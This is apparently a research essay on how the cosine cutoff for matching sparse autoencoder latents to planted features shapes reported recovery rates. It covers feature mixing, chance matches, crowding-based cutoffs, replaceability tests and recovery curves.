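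A smaller experiment with five perpendicular features isolates the effect of correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correlated one feature, the "hub", with each of the other four. Samples contained two features on average, but only 1.8 latents could fire (an L0 of 1.8). The latents for the other four features each took on a positive amount of the hub when the correlation was positive, a negative amount when it was negative, and none when there was no correlation. Stronger correlations increased the mixing, as did lowering L0 from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features. Letting the features overlap slightly made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

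Latents mix features because training minimises reconstruction error. With L0 at 5 in the 50-feature data, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the exact planted features had 4.88. An autoencoder that can't fire a latent for every active feature reconstructs the input with less error if the latents it does fire also include some of the other features likely to be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar evidence in SynthSAEBench, where stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained but slightly lowered the F1 score for firing.

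They also work through a case small enough to check by hand. Feature A is active alone on 40% of samples, A and B are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the other 20%. All strengths are 1 and only one latent can fire. A latent that points exactly along A has an error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, which averages 0.4 over all samples. A latent that mixes A and B in the ratio 60:40 has errors of 0.308 and 0.077 in the same two cases, which averages 0.154. The mixed latent's cosine with A is 0.6/√0.52, or 0.83.

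One can also solve for the best mixture. Let θ be the angle between the latent and A, $P_A$ the share of samples with A alone, and $P_{AB}$ the share with both. The average error is

$$P_A \sin^2\theta + P_{AB}(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)^2,$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{AB}/P_A$. In the example, θ is 31.7 degrees and the cosine is 0.85. If B accompanies A on only 30% of A's samples, the best latent has a cosine of 0.94 with A and contains B at a weight of 0.37. The best latent passes at 0.9 whenever B accompanies A on less than about 39% of A's samples. It is still a mixture.

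In this calculation, mixing requires only that A and B sometimes occur together, but the trained autoencoders mixed features only when they were correlated. This is probably because the calculation leaves out a real autoencoder's constant offsets, which can absorb the average amount of each feature. The autoencoder can then exploit only departures from that average.

### Which mixtures pass at 0.9

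Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot the trained cosines without listing them, but we can use geometry to work out which latents would pass. If a latent contains only its own feature and the hub, the squares of its cosines with those two add up to 1, so it passes at 0.9 when its cosine with the hub is between −0.436 and 0.436.

| Latent | Cosine with its own feature | Passes at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50-feature data, correct L0 | about 1 | Yes |
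| Cosine of ±0.3 with the hub | 0.95 | Yes |
| Cosine of ±0.4 with the hub | 0.92 | Yes |
| Cosine of ±0.5 with the hub | 0.87 | No |
| Best mixture, B on 30% of A's samples | 0.94 | Yes |
| Best mixture, B on 50% of A's samples | 0.85 | No |
| 60:40 mixture of A and B | 0.83 | No |

In the 50-feature data, a latent can fail the cutoff even if it contains little of any single other feature. If it has the same cosine with each of the 49 other features, it passes when that cosine is 0.06 and fails when it is 0.07. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to the paper, reports virtually no relation between the latents and the planted features in the extreme case where only one latent is allowed to fire. Those latents would presumably fail any reasonable cutoff.

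A contaminant is more of a problem when many latents share it. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on an earlier version of the experiment, used 20 features, one of which was positively correlated with the other 19. When L0 was 4 instead of the correct 5, that feature had no latent of its own, and the autoencoder mixed it into the latents for the other 19. Suppose each of those 19 latents had a cosine of 0.4 with it. All 19 would pass a cutoff of 0.9 and recall would be 95%, although every matched latent would respond to the same unwanted feature. Recall in the actual experiment was probably lower, because the latents for the more common features looked much more broken than the rest.

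Correcting L0 does not always remove the mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features also merges correlated features, and that narrower autoencoders do this more. When the 50-feature experiment used only 25 latents, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even those latents contained pieces of the rarer features. We should therefore expect some contamination in the matching latents when a benchmark gives a dictionary far fewer latents than planted features.

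### Whether 0.9 is close enough

A latent with a cosine of 0.9 can be good enough for detecting a feature when strengths vary little. Four fifths of its squared length lies along the planted feature, and it is very unlikely to have reached 0.9 by chance. In the 50-feature data, strengths have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the latent has a single contaminant at 0.47, a threshold of 0.7 would catch about 98% of the samples that contain the feature without the contaminant, and would almost never fire for the contaminant alone. The threshold works only because the strengths are so uniform. A contaminant at twice its usual strength would produce a response of 0.94, which is indistinguishable from a response to the real feature.

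Erasing a feature takes much more accuracy. Suppose an activation vector consists of *v* alone, and a latent has a cosine of 0.9 with *v* and otherwise contains only a single contaminant, *u*. Removing the vector's component along the latent leaves 0.19*v* − 0.39*u*, which is about a fifth of the original feature plus a negative amount of a feature that wasn't there. At a cosine of 0.99, the remainder is smaller, at 0.02*v* − 0.14*u*, but it still contains some of both features.

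Steering, or pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction to change its behaviour, also scales up the contaminant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) steers by fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value. If the latent has a cosine of 0.9 with the intended feature and its activation is fixed at 10, steering adds 9 units of that feature and 4.4 of the contaminant, which could be well beyond the contaminant's normal range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders has often given disappointing results. Steering with a mixed latent can activate combinations of features that never occur in training, such as a single token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. If the contaminant is negative, steering adds the reverse of a feature, which may not mean anything.

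That explanation is plausible but unproven, and *Steering LLMs?* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Even good results on a task wouldn't show that the directions are accurate. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on real models, autoencoders with partly random parameters scored 0.73 on causal editing, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Either this kind of editing can work with very inaccurate directions, or the test can't detect the effect of the inaccuracy.

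Even a near-perfect cosine can be insufficient for monitoring, because it measures only the direction that a latent writes. In an autoencoder that Bal deliberately degraded, 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 cutoff had a matched latent that never fired when the feature was present, and some of these matches had cosines of almost exactly 1. But for features that the network stored as opposite pairs, steering along the matched latent still worked and was highly specific, even where the latent was useless for detection.

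The acceptable amount of contamination therefore depends on what the dictionary will be used for, and the contamination formula converts that amount into a cosine cutoff. Allowing a single contaminant at up to a quarter of the feature's weight requires a cosine of at least 1/√(1 + 0.25²), or about 0.97. Allowing only a tenth of the weight requires about 0.995.

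## Choosing the cutoff

Most researchers take their cutoff from earlier papers, where values range from 0.7 to 0.99, and few derive it from the amount of contamination they can accept. An experimenter can justify a cutoff by asking how often random directions would pass it, whether one latent could pass it for two features, or how close a latent must be to a feature to replace that feature in practice. These questions can lead to very different cutoffs, even for the same test.

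### Cutoffs in use

The strictest common cutoff, 0.99, comes from signal processing. Aharon et al. used it for K-SVD without giving a reason. Mukherjee and colleagues kept it and explained briefly that it ensures near-accurate recovery. The cutoff suits their small test because an algorithm that has solved such a problem should recover the atoms almost exactly, so a strict cutoff barely lowers its score.

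Pourkamali-Anaraki, Becker and Hughes (2015), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections*, used a cutoff of 0.95. Their version of K-SVD learns from a few random measurements of each signal instead of the whole signal, which might justify a looser cutoff, but they don't say so. They planted 15 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, and both their algorithm and standard K-SVD eventually recovered all 15. We can't tell whether either would have recovered all 15 at 0.99.

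Plascencia also used 0.95, but took it from MAIS-O43, a published open problem that specifies the data, the training and the definition of success. An experimenter who accepts such a definition beforehand can't pick a flattering cutoff after seeing the results, though this doesn't make 0.95 the right cutoff.

The 0.7 cutoff comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same language-model activations, changing only the random starting weights (the "seed"), and paired the latents of one with the latents of the other. The cosines of the pairs fell into two groups, one for close counterparts and one for fairly unrelated latents, and 0.7 separates them. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, and both cosines were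 at least 0.7. By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents.

Later papers adopted the 0.7 cutoff. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) applies it to decoder directions only. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses it both with and without the encoder.

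| Work | Latents compared with | Cutoff | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon et al. | 50 planted atoms | 0.99 | None |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 50 planted atoms | 0.99 | Near-accurate recovery |
| Pourkamali-Anaraki and colleagues | 15 planted atoms | 0.95 | None |
| Plascencia | 256 planted features | 0.95 | Part of the open problem |
| Chen and colleagues | Planted features | Depends on the features; 0.946 in one test | No latent should match two features |
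| Paulo and Belrose | A second trained autoencoder | 0.7 | Cosines form two groups |
| Lim and colleagues | Other trained autoencoders | 0.7 | Earlier work |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Other trained autoencoders | 0.7 | Earlier work |

Other tests with planted features use cutoffs in between. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if its cosine was above 0.8, and Bal used a cutoff of 0.90. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged the cosines instead of using a cutoff.

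A shared cutoff makes results easier to compare only if the rest of the matching rule is also the same. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent from another seed. When they also required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, with both cosines above 0.7, the share fell to 1.7% for the same autoencoders.

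The papers that use a 0.7 cutoff have no planted features, so their matches show that a latent is reproducible but not that it is correct. If correlated features cause one autoencoder to learn a mixture of them, a second autoencoder will probably learn the same mixture, and the two wrong latents could then have a cosine of nearly 1 with each other.

Even when the latents' errors are unrelated, a cosine between latents from two seeds is not equivalent to a cosine with the planted feature. If two latents each have a cosine of *c* with the same planted feature, and the leftover parts of their directions are perpendicular, their cosine with each other is *c*². A cosine of 0.7 between seeds would then correspond to 0.84 with the feature, and two latents that each pass at 0.9 might have a cosine of only 0.81 with each other. It would therefore be a mistake to reuse 0.7 in a planted test just because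 it is familiar.

### How often a random direction passes

A match is weak evidence of recovery if random latents would match just as often. The chance that a random latent matches a planted feature is the fraction of all directions that lie within the cutoff angle of the feature. At a cosine cutoff of 0.9, that angle is 25.8 degrees.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the cap covers 51.7 of its 360 degrees, or 14%. In three dimensions the share is (1 − τ)/2, or 5%. The general formula for a positive cutoff in *d* dimensions is

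$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\, \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics software. In Python's SciPy library, the formula is `0.5 * betainc((d - 1) / 2, 0.5, 1 - tau**2)`.

With *M* independent random latents, the chance that at least one matches a given feature is

$$1 - (1 - p)^M,$$

which is also the average any-match recall of a random dictionary. At a cutoff of 0.9 it varies enormously:

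| Dimensions | Chance per latent | Random latents | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 5 | 54% |
| 3 | 5% | 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 8 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.4 in 100 million | 50 | 0.00007% |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁷ | 3,200 | Practically 0 |

At a cosine cutoff of 0.9, five random latents in a plane would "recover" 54% of the planted features on average. If five planted features are evenly spaced around the circle, their caps don't overlap and together cover 72% of it, which is also the average precision of a random dictionary. Two-dimensional examples are popular because people can draw them, but recovery rates at this cutoff are very weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the features.

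In 100 dimensions, the same cutoff rules out chance matches. With 3,200 random latents, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test, a planted feature's best cosine would typically be about 0.35. The common approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln M / d}$ gives 0.40, which is slightly high but good enough for a quick check. Even at a cutoff of 0.5, a random dictionary would match only about half a feature out of 3,200 on average.

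Small tests can fall between these extremes. Bal's autoencoders had 128 latents in eight dimensions, and Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, which doubles the chance that a random latent matches a given feature. At a cutoff of 0.90, random latents would match about 11% of the features, or between two and three of the 22. Bal's best autoencoder matched all 22, so chance doesn't explain that result, but a recall of 15% in that set-up would be little better than chance. Chance matches are much more common at lower cutoffs. With 100 random latents in ten dimensions, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 raises average recall from 0.8% to 56%.

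The chance level also helps when almost no features are recovered, as with Plascencia's autoencoders at a cutoff of 0.95. Their median best cosine, averaged over the 20 runs at each setting, ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. A random dictionary of 256 latents in the same 64 dimensions would have a median of about 0.34, so training had brought the latents closer to the features than chance would, though most were still far off.

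These calculations assume that every direction is equally likely. Vectors with only non-negative entries, which are common in genomics, crowd into one corner of the space and have much higher cosines by chance. It is safer to measure the chance level than to rely on the formula, and two inexpensive controls do this:

- **A random dictionary.** Draw as many random directions as the trained dictionary has latents, and score them with the same code, cutoff and counting rule.
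- **An untrained dictionary.** Score the autoencoder as it was before the first training step.

The two controls can give very different results if the starting dictionary was built from the data. Mukherjee and colleagues started their algorithms from training signals, each a mix of three atoms with normally distributed strengths. In some signals, one atom is much stronger than the other two, so the signal points close to that atom. If we ignore noise and treat the three atoms as perpendicular, about 30% of signals have an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with one of their atoms. A starting dictionary of 50 training signals would match about 26% of the 50 planted atoms before any training, while a random dictionary would match almost none. At 0.99, the starting dictionary's match rate drops to about 3%. That drop is a better reason to use 0.99 in that test than the one the paper gives.

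Some papers already include controls of this kind. Chen and colleagues plot the average best cosine of randomly initialised latents beside their trained results. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their trained dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the others, and found that no match with the rotated dictionary reached 0.7. They also found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 in two of the three sparsity settings, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. These results suggest that 0.7 is a sound cutoff for recognising the same latent in another seed, at least in a space of 512 dimensions.

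The control for a recovery rate has to use the best match, because the average cosine between random directions is much lower. Jedryszek and Crook note that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, which is a suitable baseline for their purpose of judging how perpendicular a dictionary's directions are. But the best match to a planted feature among 16,384 random latents would typically have a cosine of about 0.18.

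### When planted features lie close together

Ruling out luck does not ensure that a match identifies one feature. If two planted features are close enough, a latent halfway between them passes for both. Suppose the features have a cosine of ρ with each other, so that the angle between them is arccos ρ. The latent is half that angle from each, and its cosine with each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}.$$

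This is at least τ when

$$\rho \ge 2\tau^2 - 1.$$

At a cutoff of 0.9, two features need a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other for one latent to match both. This minimum rises to 0.81 at a cutoff of 0.95 and 0.96 at 0.99, and falls to 0.28 at 0.8. At 0.7, even perpendicular features are close enough, which is how L4 in the six-latent example matched both f3 and f4. The halfway point between two features is the best position for matching both, so if no pair of features reaches the minimum, no latent can match two.

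Whether one latent can match two features depends on how many features the experimenter packs into the space. At a cutoff of 0.9, the two features must have a cosine of at least 0.62. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.49, which is too low. At the 0.8 cutoff that Korznikov and colleagues used, a typical feature has about seven neighbours close enough to share a latent with it. Their autoencoders may not have learned such latents, but the cutoff would not have excluded them. Fifty random directions in 20 dimensions usually include one or two pairs with a cosine above 0.62, so double matches are possible at 0.9 but not at 0.99.

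Chen and colleagues set their cutoff from this geometry. For their Feature Recovery Rate, which is recall with absolute cosines, they choose τ as follows:

1. Find the two planted features with the highest cosine, and call the angle between them θ.
2. Divide θ by three.
3. Set τ = cos(θ/3).

Each feature then has a cone around it with a half-angle of θ/3, and a latent matches the feature if it lies inside the cone. The features are at least θ apart, so the cones can't overlap. Cones with a half-angle of θ/2 could touch, but θ/3 leaves a gap between them, so a latent that matches one feature is at least twice as far, in angle, from every other feature as from the one it matches.

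For five evenly spaced features in a plane, θ is 360/5 = 72 degrees. A third of that is 24 degrees, so the cutoff is cos 24° = 0.914. A lower cutoff, just above cos 36° = 0.809, would be enough to prevent double matches. For perpendicular features, θ is 90 degrees, so the cutoff is cos 30° = 0.866.

The rule can set the cutoff too low when the matching ignores signs, as Chen and colleagues' recovery rate does. They compute θ from signed cosines, which miss cases where one feature lies close to the reverse of another. In the five-feature example, put the features at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The reverse of the feature at 216 degrees is at 36 degrees, so a latent at 18 degrees has an absolute cosine of 0.951 with both that feature and the one at 0. It therefore counts as a match for both at a cutoff of 0.914. Using the largest absolute cosine in step 1 fixes this by reducing θ to 36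 degrees, which raises the cutoff to cos 12° = 0.978. With many random features in a high-dimensional space, the correction is usually small.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues planted 256 features in 48 dimensions and trained 2,048 latents. Their cutoff was 0.946, which implies that the closest pair of features was about 57 degrees apart. They then varied how often features occurred together, but kept the features and dimensions the same, so the cutoff did not change. Recovery fell sharply as their measure of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 1/16, the limit their theory predicts. Below the limit, the best cosines had a clear peak that marked the learned features, but at the limit this peak was gone. The drop in recovery is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the exact cutoff.

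The cutoff would change in other comparisons. Packing the same number of features into fewer dimensions brings the closest pair closer together, which raises the cutoff. If an experimenter recomputes the cutoff for each dimension, some of the fall in recall will come from the stricter cutoff. The cutoff also depends on a single pair, so adding one feature with a cosine of 0.9 to an existing one would raise it to at least 0.989 for all the others. Giving each feature its own cutoff, based on a third of the angle to its nearest neighbour, would avoid this and still keep the cones from overlapping, but there would no longer be a single cutoff to report with the recovery rate.

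Accounting for chance can give a very different cutoff from accounting for crowding. The next table gives the cutoff at which a random dictionary would recover 1% of the features on average, and the cutoff from Chen and colleagues' rule. Both use signed cosines. Apart from 0.914 and 0.946, the values in the last column are typical for random features.

| Planted features | Dimensions | Latents | Random recall of 1% | cos(θ/3) |
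|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, evenly spaced | 2 | 5 | 0.99998 | 0.914 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 48 | 2,048 | 0.59 | 0.946 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 3,200 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

In two dimensions, chance matches are harder to rule out than ambiguous ones. At a cutoff of 0.914, five random latents would still recover 51% of the features, so a match can be unambiguous and still be due to chance. No sensible cutoff can fix this, and the experimenter needs more dimensions. In the larger tests, a cutoff high enough to separate neighbouring features also rules out chance matches by a wide margin. Neither criterion ensures that a latent contains only one feature. For perpendicular features, the rule gives a cutoff of 0.866, which still allows a latent to contain a second feature at 58% of the weight of the first.

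### Fitting the cutoff to a use

The most direct way to decide whether two directions are close enough is to swap one for the other and see whether anything important changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) does this for pairs of latents from separately trained autoencoders. Its experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of vectors, and have no planted features.

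In each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on one layer of the network, using a different seed for each. From each autoencoder Li sampled 128 latents and paired every one with its match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. The matching was one-to-one and maximised the total cosine between decoder directions. Li then tested each pair in four steps:

1. Subtract the first latent's contribution from the layer's activations, run the rest of the network, and record how the output changes. This is called ablating the latent.
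2. Do the same with the matched latent from the other autoencoder.
3. Divide the squared distance between the two changes by the squared size of the first change.
4. Pass the pair if the result is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

Running the later layers for every latent is slow, so Li looked for cosine cutoffs that would predict the outcome. Li tried every pair of cutoffs in steps of 0.01 on a separate development setting and kept the pair that agreed with the test most often. The resulting rule predicts a pass when the cosine is at least 0.96 between the decoder directions and at least 0.71 between the encoder directions. It agreed with the test on 2,505 of the 2,560 development pairs. Li then applied the rule unchanged to three new settings.

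| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the test, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Wrong predictions by the cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Passing pairs that it rejected | 53 | 65 | 71 |
| Failing pairs that it accepted | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |

The rule was wrong on at most 3.4% of pairs, and most of its errors were rejections of replaceable pairs. At least 98% of the pairs it accepted were replaceable. The familiar cutoff of 0.7 did much worse as a test of replaceability. In the three new settings, every replaceable pair had both cosines above 0.7, but in DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 were not replaceable. A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore useful for ruling pairs out but too loose for accepting them.

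Li's controls show that the passes were not due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions. Another check casts doubt on relying on decoder cosines. Li copied each autoencoder and shuffled the copy's encoders among its latents, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its match, but none of the 640 pairs tested passed.

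#### Why the decoder cutoff came out so high

Li also tried a rule that compares what the two latents add to the layer itself, without running the later layers. Divide the squared difference between their contributions by the squared size of the first contribution, summed over all the data. With decoder directions of length one, this error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine and *r* is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. In this formula, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, so it is close to 1 when they fire on the same inputs in the same proportions. Predicting a pass when the error was at most 0.25 gave only 34, 23 and 34 wrong predictions in the three settings. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on fresh images and on a second sample of latents.

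The formula helps explain the 0.96. For given *c* and ρ, the error reaches its minimum of 1 − (*c*ρ)² when *r* = *c*ρ. Even if the two latents fire identically, keeping the error at or below 0.25 requires a decoder cosine of at least √0.75, or 0.87. Real latents don't fire identically, so the decoder cosine has to be higher. At *c* = 0.96 and equal activation sizes, ρ can fall to 0.91 before the pair fails.

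Fitting a cutoff to a use still requires an arbitrary number, here the error limit of 0.25, but a tolerated error is easier to argue about than a cosine. Allowing an error of 0.5 would lower the smallest possible decoder cosine to 0.71, and allowing only 0.1 would raise it to 0.95. In DINOv2's layer 6, 16% of pairs passed Li's output test at a limit of 0.5, and 7.5% passed at 0.1.

#### From other seeds to planted features

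Li's cutoff of 0.96 is a decent rough guide for planted tests, since it is close to the 0.97 that keeps a single contaminant to a quarter of the feature's weight. But Li fitted it to two image networks and to pairs of latents that both came from training. Both latents in a pair could contain the same unwanted feature and still replace each other perfectly, so passing Li's test doesn't show that either one matches a planted feature.

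The encoder cutoff carries over even less well, because a planted feature has a direction and a list of strengths but no encoder. One could compare the latent's encoder with the planted direction, but the best encoder for a feature may have to tilt away from that direction to avoid responding to overlapping features.

An experimenter with planted features doesn't need a substitute for the encoder cutoff, because they know the features' true strengths. In the layer error, they can replace the first latent's contribution to each sample with the feature's own. Then *c* is the cosine between the latent and the planted feature, ρ is the cosine between the latent's activations and the feature's true strengths, and *r* compares their sizes. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.96 with its feature and activations of the right overall size. If ρ is 0.95, the error is 0.18 and the latent passes at a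 cutoff of 0.25. If ρ is 0.85, the error is 0.37 and it fails. A latent with a cosine of 0.9 can also pass, but only if ρ is at least 0.96.

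## How far the reported rate moves with the cutoff

Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a recovery percentage depends on how one matches learned directions to the true ones, but the size of the effect varies widely. Some dictionaries have the same recall at a cutoff of 0.6 as at 0.95, while others lose nearly all of their matches between 0.90 and 0.95. A researcher who can defend a cutoff of 0.9 can usually defend 0.95 too, so readers need to know how much the result would have changed.

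### The recovery curve

The recovery curve is recall plotted against the cutoff. Drawing it takes no more computation than a single recall, because both use the best cosine $c_i$ of every planted feature. The curve starts at 1 if every best cosine is positive, and it drops by 1/*m* at each feature's best cosine. In the six-latent example, the best cosines are 0.71, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.97, so recall is 4/4 up to a cutoff of 0.71, 3/4 up to 0.86, 2/4 up to 0.91, 1/4 up to 0.97, and 0 beyond that.

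Raising the cutoff lowers recall by the share of features whose best cosines lie between the old cutoff and the new one. Suppose one dictionary has learned 60% of the features almost perfectly, with best cosines between 0.97 and 1, and missed the rest, with best cosines between 0.2 and 0.5. In a second dictionary, the best cosines follow a bell curve centred on 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

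| Cutoff | Recall with two clusters | Recall with a single hump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 4% |

Any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.97 gives the same recall for the dictionary whose cosines form two clusters. When the cosines form a single hump, as in the other dictionary, moving the cutoff by 0.01 near 0.9 changes recall by eight or nine percentage points. A reader can learn very little about such a dictionary from a recall of 31% at 0.9 without also knowing that the cosines are distributed this way.

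The same training method can produce either shape. In Chen and colleagues' test, the peak of learned features disappeared once features occurred together too often.

Recall can't rise as the cutoff rises, so some comparisons don't require the full curve. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 features at a cutoff of 0.8, so it can't have recovered more than 3 at any stricter cutoff.

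The latents' best cosines give a precision curve in the same way, and it can't rise either as the cutoff gets stricter. In an ordinary detector, a stricter confidence threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. A stricter cosine cutoff can lower precision and recall but never raise them, because it changes which detections count as correct, not how many there are. An experimenter therefore can't choose the cutoff by maximising F1, because that would always select the loosest one.

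### The area under the curve

The area under the recovery curve from 0 to 1 is the average best cosine, with negative values counted as zero. The proof takes two lines. A best cosine $c_i$ passes every cutoff from 0 up to $c_i$, so the length of the interval of cutoffs that it passes is $\max(c_i, 0)$. Averaging over the features gives

$$\int_0^1 \text{Recall}(\tau)\,d\tau \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,d\tau \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(c_i, 0),$$

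where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the six-latent example, the area is 0.71 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.8625, which is also the average of the four best cosines.

The mean max cosine similarity of Sharkey and colleagues therefore summarizes the recovery curve in one number. The one-to-one average that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use is close to the area under a one-to-one curve, but the two can differ because their average uses a single pairing of latents and features, while one-to-one recall uses the best pairing at each cutoff. With the same cosines and the same denominator, the area is at least as large as their average.

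Averaging over all cutoffs avoids having to choose one, but it gives the range from 0 to 0.5 as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 1. A random dictionary in Plascencia's set-up has a median best cosine of about 0.34, so it gets roughly a third of the area under the curve without any training.

Researchers in object detection met a similar problem and averaged over part of the range. They test methods that propose boxes around the objects in a photograph, and count an object as found if a proposed box overlaps it by enough. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, and the traditional cutoff is 0.5. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) averages recall over cutoffs from 0.5 to 1 instead. For cosines and a general lower limit *a*, the same average is

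$$\frac{1}{1-a}\int_a^1 \text{Recall}(\tau)\,d\tau \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\max(c_i - a,\, 0)}{1-a}.$$

A feature gets no credit below *a*, and its credit then rises steadily to 1 for a perfect match.

The object-detection study could also check which score was most useful, because the proposed boxes feed into a second program that recognises the objects. Recall at 0.5 correlated only weakly with that program's accuracy, while average recall from 0.5 to 1 correlated strongly. One fast method, Bing, had high recall at 0.5, but its recall fell sharply at stricter cutoffs. Another, EdgeBoxes, has settings that trade the number of objects found against how tightly the boxes fit, so its users could tune it to whichever cutoff they planned to report. An experimenter who picks an autoencoder's sparsity setting by its recall at 0.9 similarly risks choosing one that scores well at that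 cutoff but poorly at others.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose dictionary A has a best cosine of 0.92 for every planted feature, and dictionary B has 0.99 for half of them and 0.60 for the other half.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Recall at 0.9 | 100% | 50% |
| Recall at 0.95 | 0% | 50% |
| Average best cosine | 0.92 | 0.795 |
| Average recall from 0.5 to 1 | 84% | 59% |
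| Average recall from 0.9 to 1 | 20% | 45% |

A paper that used a cutoff of 0.9 would report that A found all the planted features and B only half, while one that used 0.95 would report that A found none. Both reports would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other cutoff gives a different result.

Averaging doesn't settle which dictionary is better, because it replaces the choice of cutoff with the choice of a lower limit, *a*. The ordinary average favours A, but average recall favours B once *a* is above 0.85. The better dictionary depends on what it will be used for. Every latent in A could contain a second feature at 43% of the weight of its own, which may be tolerable for rough detection across all the features. B would be better for erasing a feature, if the feature is among the half that B learned well. B's other latents could contain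 more of something else than of their closest feature.

Two dictionaries keep the same ranking at every cutoff only if one dictionary's recovery curve is never below the other's. That dictionary then also has at least as high a median and average best cosine, and it does at least as well on any score that averages credit over the features and never gives less credit for a higher best cosine.

Such clear wins may be uncommon. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train programs to play many video games, plot the same kind of curve for the share of game scores above each level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends these plots but notes that, with many games, one method's curve is rarely above another's throughout, and that the curves often cross several times. Few papers publish enough recovery curves to tell whether they cross as often.

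### Plascencia's 200 autoencoders

Plascencia's results contain several reversals, along with a very steep fall in recall. All the autoencoders use the simplest standard design, with an L1 penalty. The open problem behind the experiment, MAIS-O43, keeps the 256 planted features in 64 dimensions fixed and specifies 165 combinations of three settings:

- the number of latents;
- the strength of the sparsity penalty, λ;
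- the share of features that belong to nested parent–child pairs.

Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders from different random starting weights for each of ten combinations. Each autoencoder went through 200,000 updates, and every update used all 262,144 training samples.

The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but far too many latents fired. In the best-aligned combination with 256 latents, about 115 latents fired on an average sample, which contained only about six planted features. The next table gives the six combinations in which half of the features belonged to nested pairs. All entries are averages over 20 autoencoders.

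| Latents | Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 | Recall at 0.90 | Recall at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

In the best-aligned combination with 256 latents (λ = 0.003), about 23 features reached 0.90, but only about one reached the 0.95 that the open problem requires. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 features. Together they made 215 matches at 0.95 out of a possible 51,200, and about 185 of those matches came from the 20 autoencoders with 512 latents.

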